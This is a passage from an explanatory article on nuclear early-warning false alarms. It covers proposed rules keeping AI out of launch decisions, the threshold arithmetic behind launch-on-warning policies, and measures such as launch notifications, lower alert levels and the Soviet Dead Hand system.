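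A Senate committee's draft of the next defence bill contains a stricter rule, which would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a record of failures and near misses in military AI. If that record covered warning systems, it would avoid repeating NORAD's mistake of keeping no count of its computer faults before June 1980. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate committee had passed its own, so the ban was not yet law.

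In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's agreement a valuable first step. IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump in September to obtain a commitment directly from Xi. After Trump and Xi met that month, their countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

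These commitments rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself. But a president who ordered a launch because of a badly inflated score would probably have complied with all of them. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and notes that countries have no agreed definition of it. A more useful rule for warning systems would specify what the human has to see, such as separate results from two types of sensor. Such a rule would be harder to negotiate, because verifying it would require a country to reveal how its warning system works.

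There may still be time to write such rules. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than other uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning.

### Why some planners accept more false alarms

Every measure that makes an alarm more credible by requiring more evidence also raises the risk of missing an attack or responding too late. Planners who fear a first strike that destroys most of their weapons before they can retaliate have a coherent reason to object to these measures.

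Barrett distinguishes two policies for responding before an attack does its damage, *launch on warning* and *launch under attack*. Launch under attack requires more evidence, usually from more independent sensors, so it takes longer. Other things being equal, launch on warning has more potential for false indications of attack. Some Russian analysts still prefer it, because Russia's forces might not survive long enough to retaliate later.

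Their preference follows from the same arithmetic as the optimal threshold. Launching makes sense only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

cost of a false launch ÷ (cost of a false launch + cost of failing to launch in a real attack)

| How a planner compares the two mistakes | Chance of a real attack needed to justify launching |
|---|---|
| A false launch is 10 times as bad | 91% |
| They are equally bad | 50% |
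| Failing to launch is 3 times as bad | 25% |

A country with submarines safely at sea belongs near the top of the table because it can retaliate even if it waits. A planner whose forces are all in known silos may think waiting means losing everything, and so belongs nearer the bottom. In a crisis, an alarm with a 38 percent chance of being real would justify a launch only for the planner in the last row.

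How likely the planner already thinks an attack is also matters. The 38 percent figure assumed a 10 percent chance of attack over 30 days. Someone who put that chance at 30 percent would think the same alarm about 65 percent likely to be real, which is enough for the planner in the middle row as well. Barrett notes that Russian worries about an American first strike grew after two American analysts argued in 2006 that the United States could carry one out.

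China has similar reasons to value speed. Richter and Tom attribute its interest in rapid response to its history of having a small nuclear force and facing threats from major powers. A 2020 Chinese military textbook treats fast reaction and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for the country's nuclear forces, and barely mentions false alarms.

The argument counts a launch as a benefit, but retaliating doesn't save the cities that the attack was going to destroy. Planners would answer that the main benefit is deterrence, since an enemy who expects a launch on warning may never attack. But deterrence is a stronger reason to appear ready to launch than to launch on an alarm that has a 38 percent chance of being real. If a crisis made false alarms three times as frequent, the same alarm would have only a 17 percent chance of being real, and even the most worried planner in the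 table should wait.

This disagreement comes largely from the vulnerability of the weapons, so better sensors alone won't remove it. A country that expects its forces to survive an attack can demand stronger evidence from the same warning system. Barrett therefore suggests that the United States encourage Russia to make its forces and command systems more survivable. But American planners would then lose some of their ability to destroy those forces, an ability that US strategy in 2013 required them to keep.

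### Making a fast answer less necessary

Extra time helps because officers resolve most false alarms quickly. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, where an alarm takes three and a half minutes to resolve on average, each extra eight minutes cuts the share still unresolved to a tenth. For alarms about nearby submarines, eight more minutes would cut that share from 40 percent to 4 percent. Some faults take much longer to understand, so the real improvement may be smaller.

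Keeping submarines farther away is one way to gain those minutes. In the model, both this and lower alert levels made a mistaken launch less likely. Barrett and colleagues did not assess how either change would affect the chance of deliberate war, and cautioned against recommending them without that assessment. Forces on low alert are slower to respond and may be easier to destroy. Returning them to high alert during a crisis could also look like preparation for an attack.

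Launch notifications give officers a harmless explanation before the alarm sounds. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the launch and impact areas. Notices cost almost nothing to send, but they have to reach the right people. Russian radar crews apparently never received the notice of the 1995 research rocket. A country could also announce a test to disguise an attack, so officers should discount only the launches that match the notice.

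Barrett suggests going further by reviving talks on a joint warning centre, or letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos. Silo sensors would usefully supplement satellites and radars because sunlight on clouds can't make them report an open silo. However, Russia would have to trust equipment on American soil, and the sensors wouldn't detect submarine launches. Barrett also mentions taking some land-based missiles off alert in a way that Russia could verify, which would reduce the threat to Russian forces but also slow an American response.

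Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation altogether. He also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop a faulty system from issuing an order, but it wouldn't correct a false report that a person already believed.

The Soviet Union tried to reduce the pressure to launch on warning by developing Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system that would allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how fully it was deployed. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with them, an officer in a bunker could launch. Generals who trusted the system would have less reason to act on a warning alone, and Barrett reports that some Western analysts consider it less dangerous than launching on warning.

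Dead Hand also has a base-rate problem. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, as much as a very small nuclear weapon. American satellites initially registered one such explosion over the Pacific in October 1990 as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to establish what it was. An asteroid could mislead Dead Hand only if it exploded in the wrong place while communications were down, which is very unlikely. But if that happened, the officer in the bunker would have little other information to help distinguish it from an attack.
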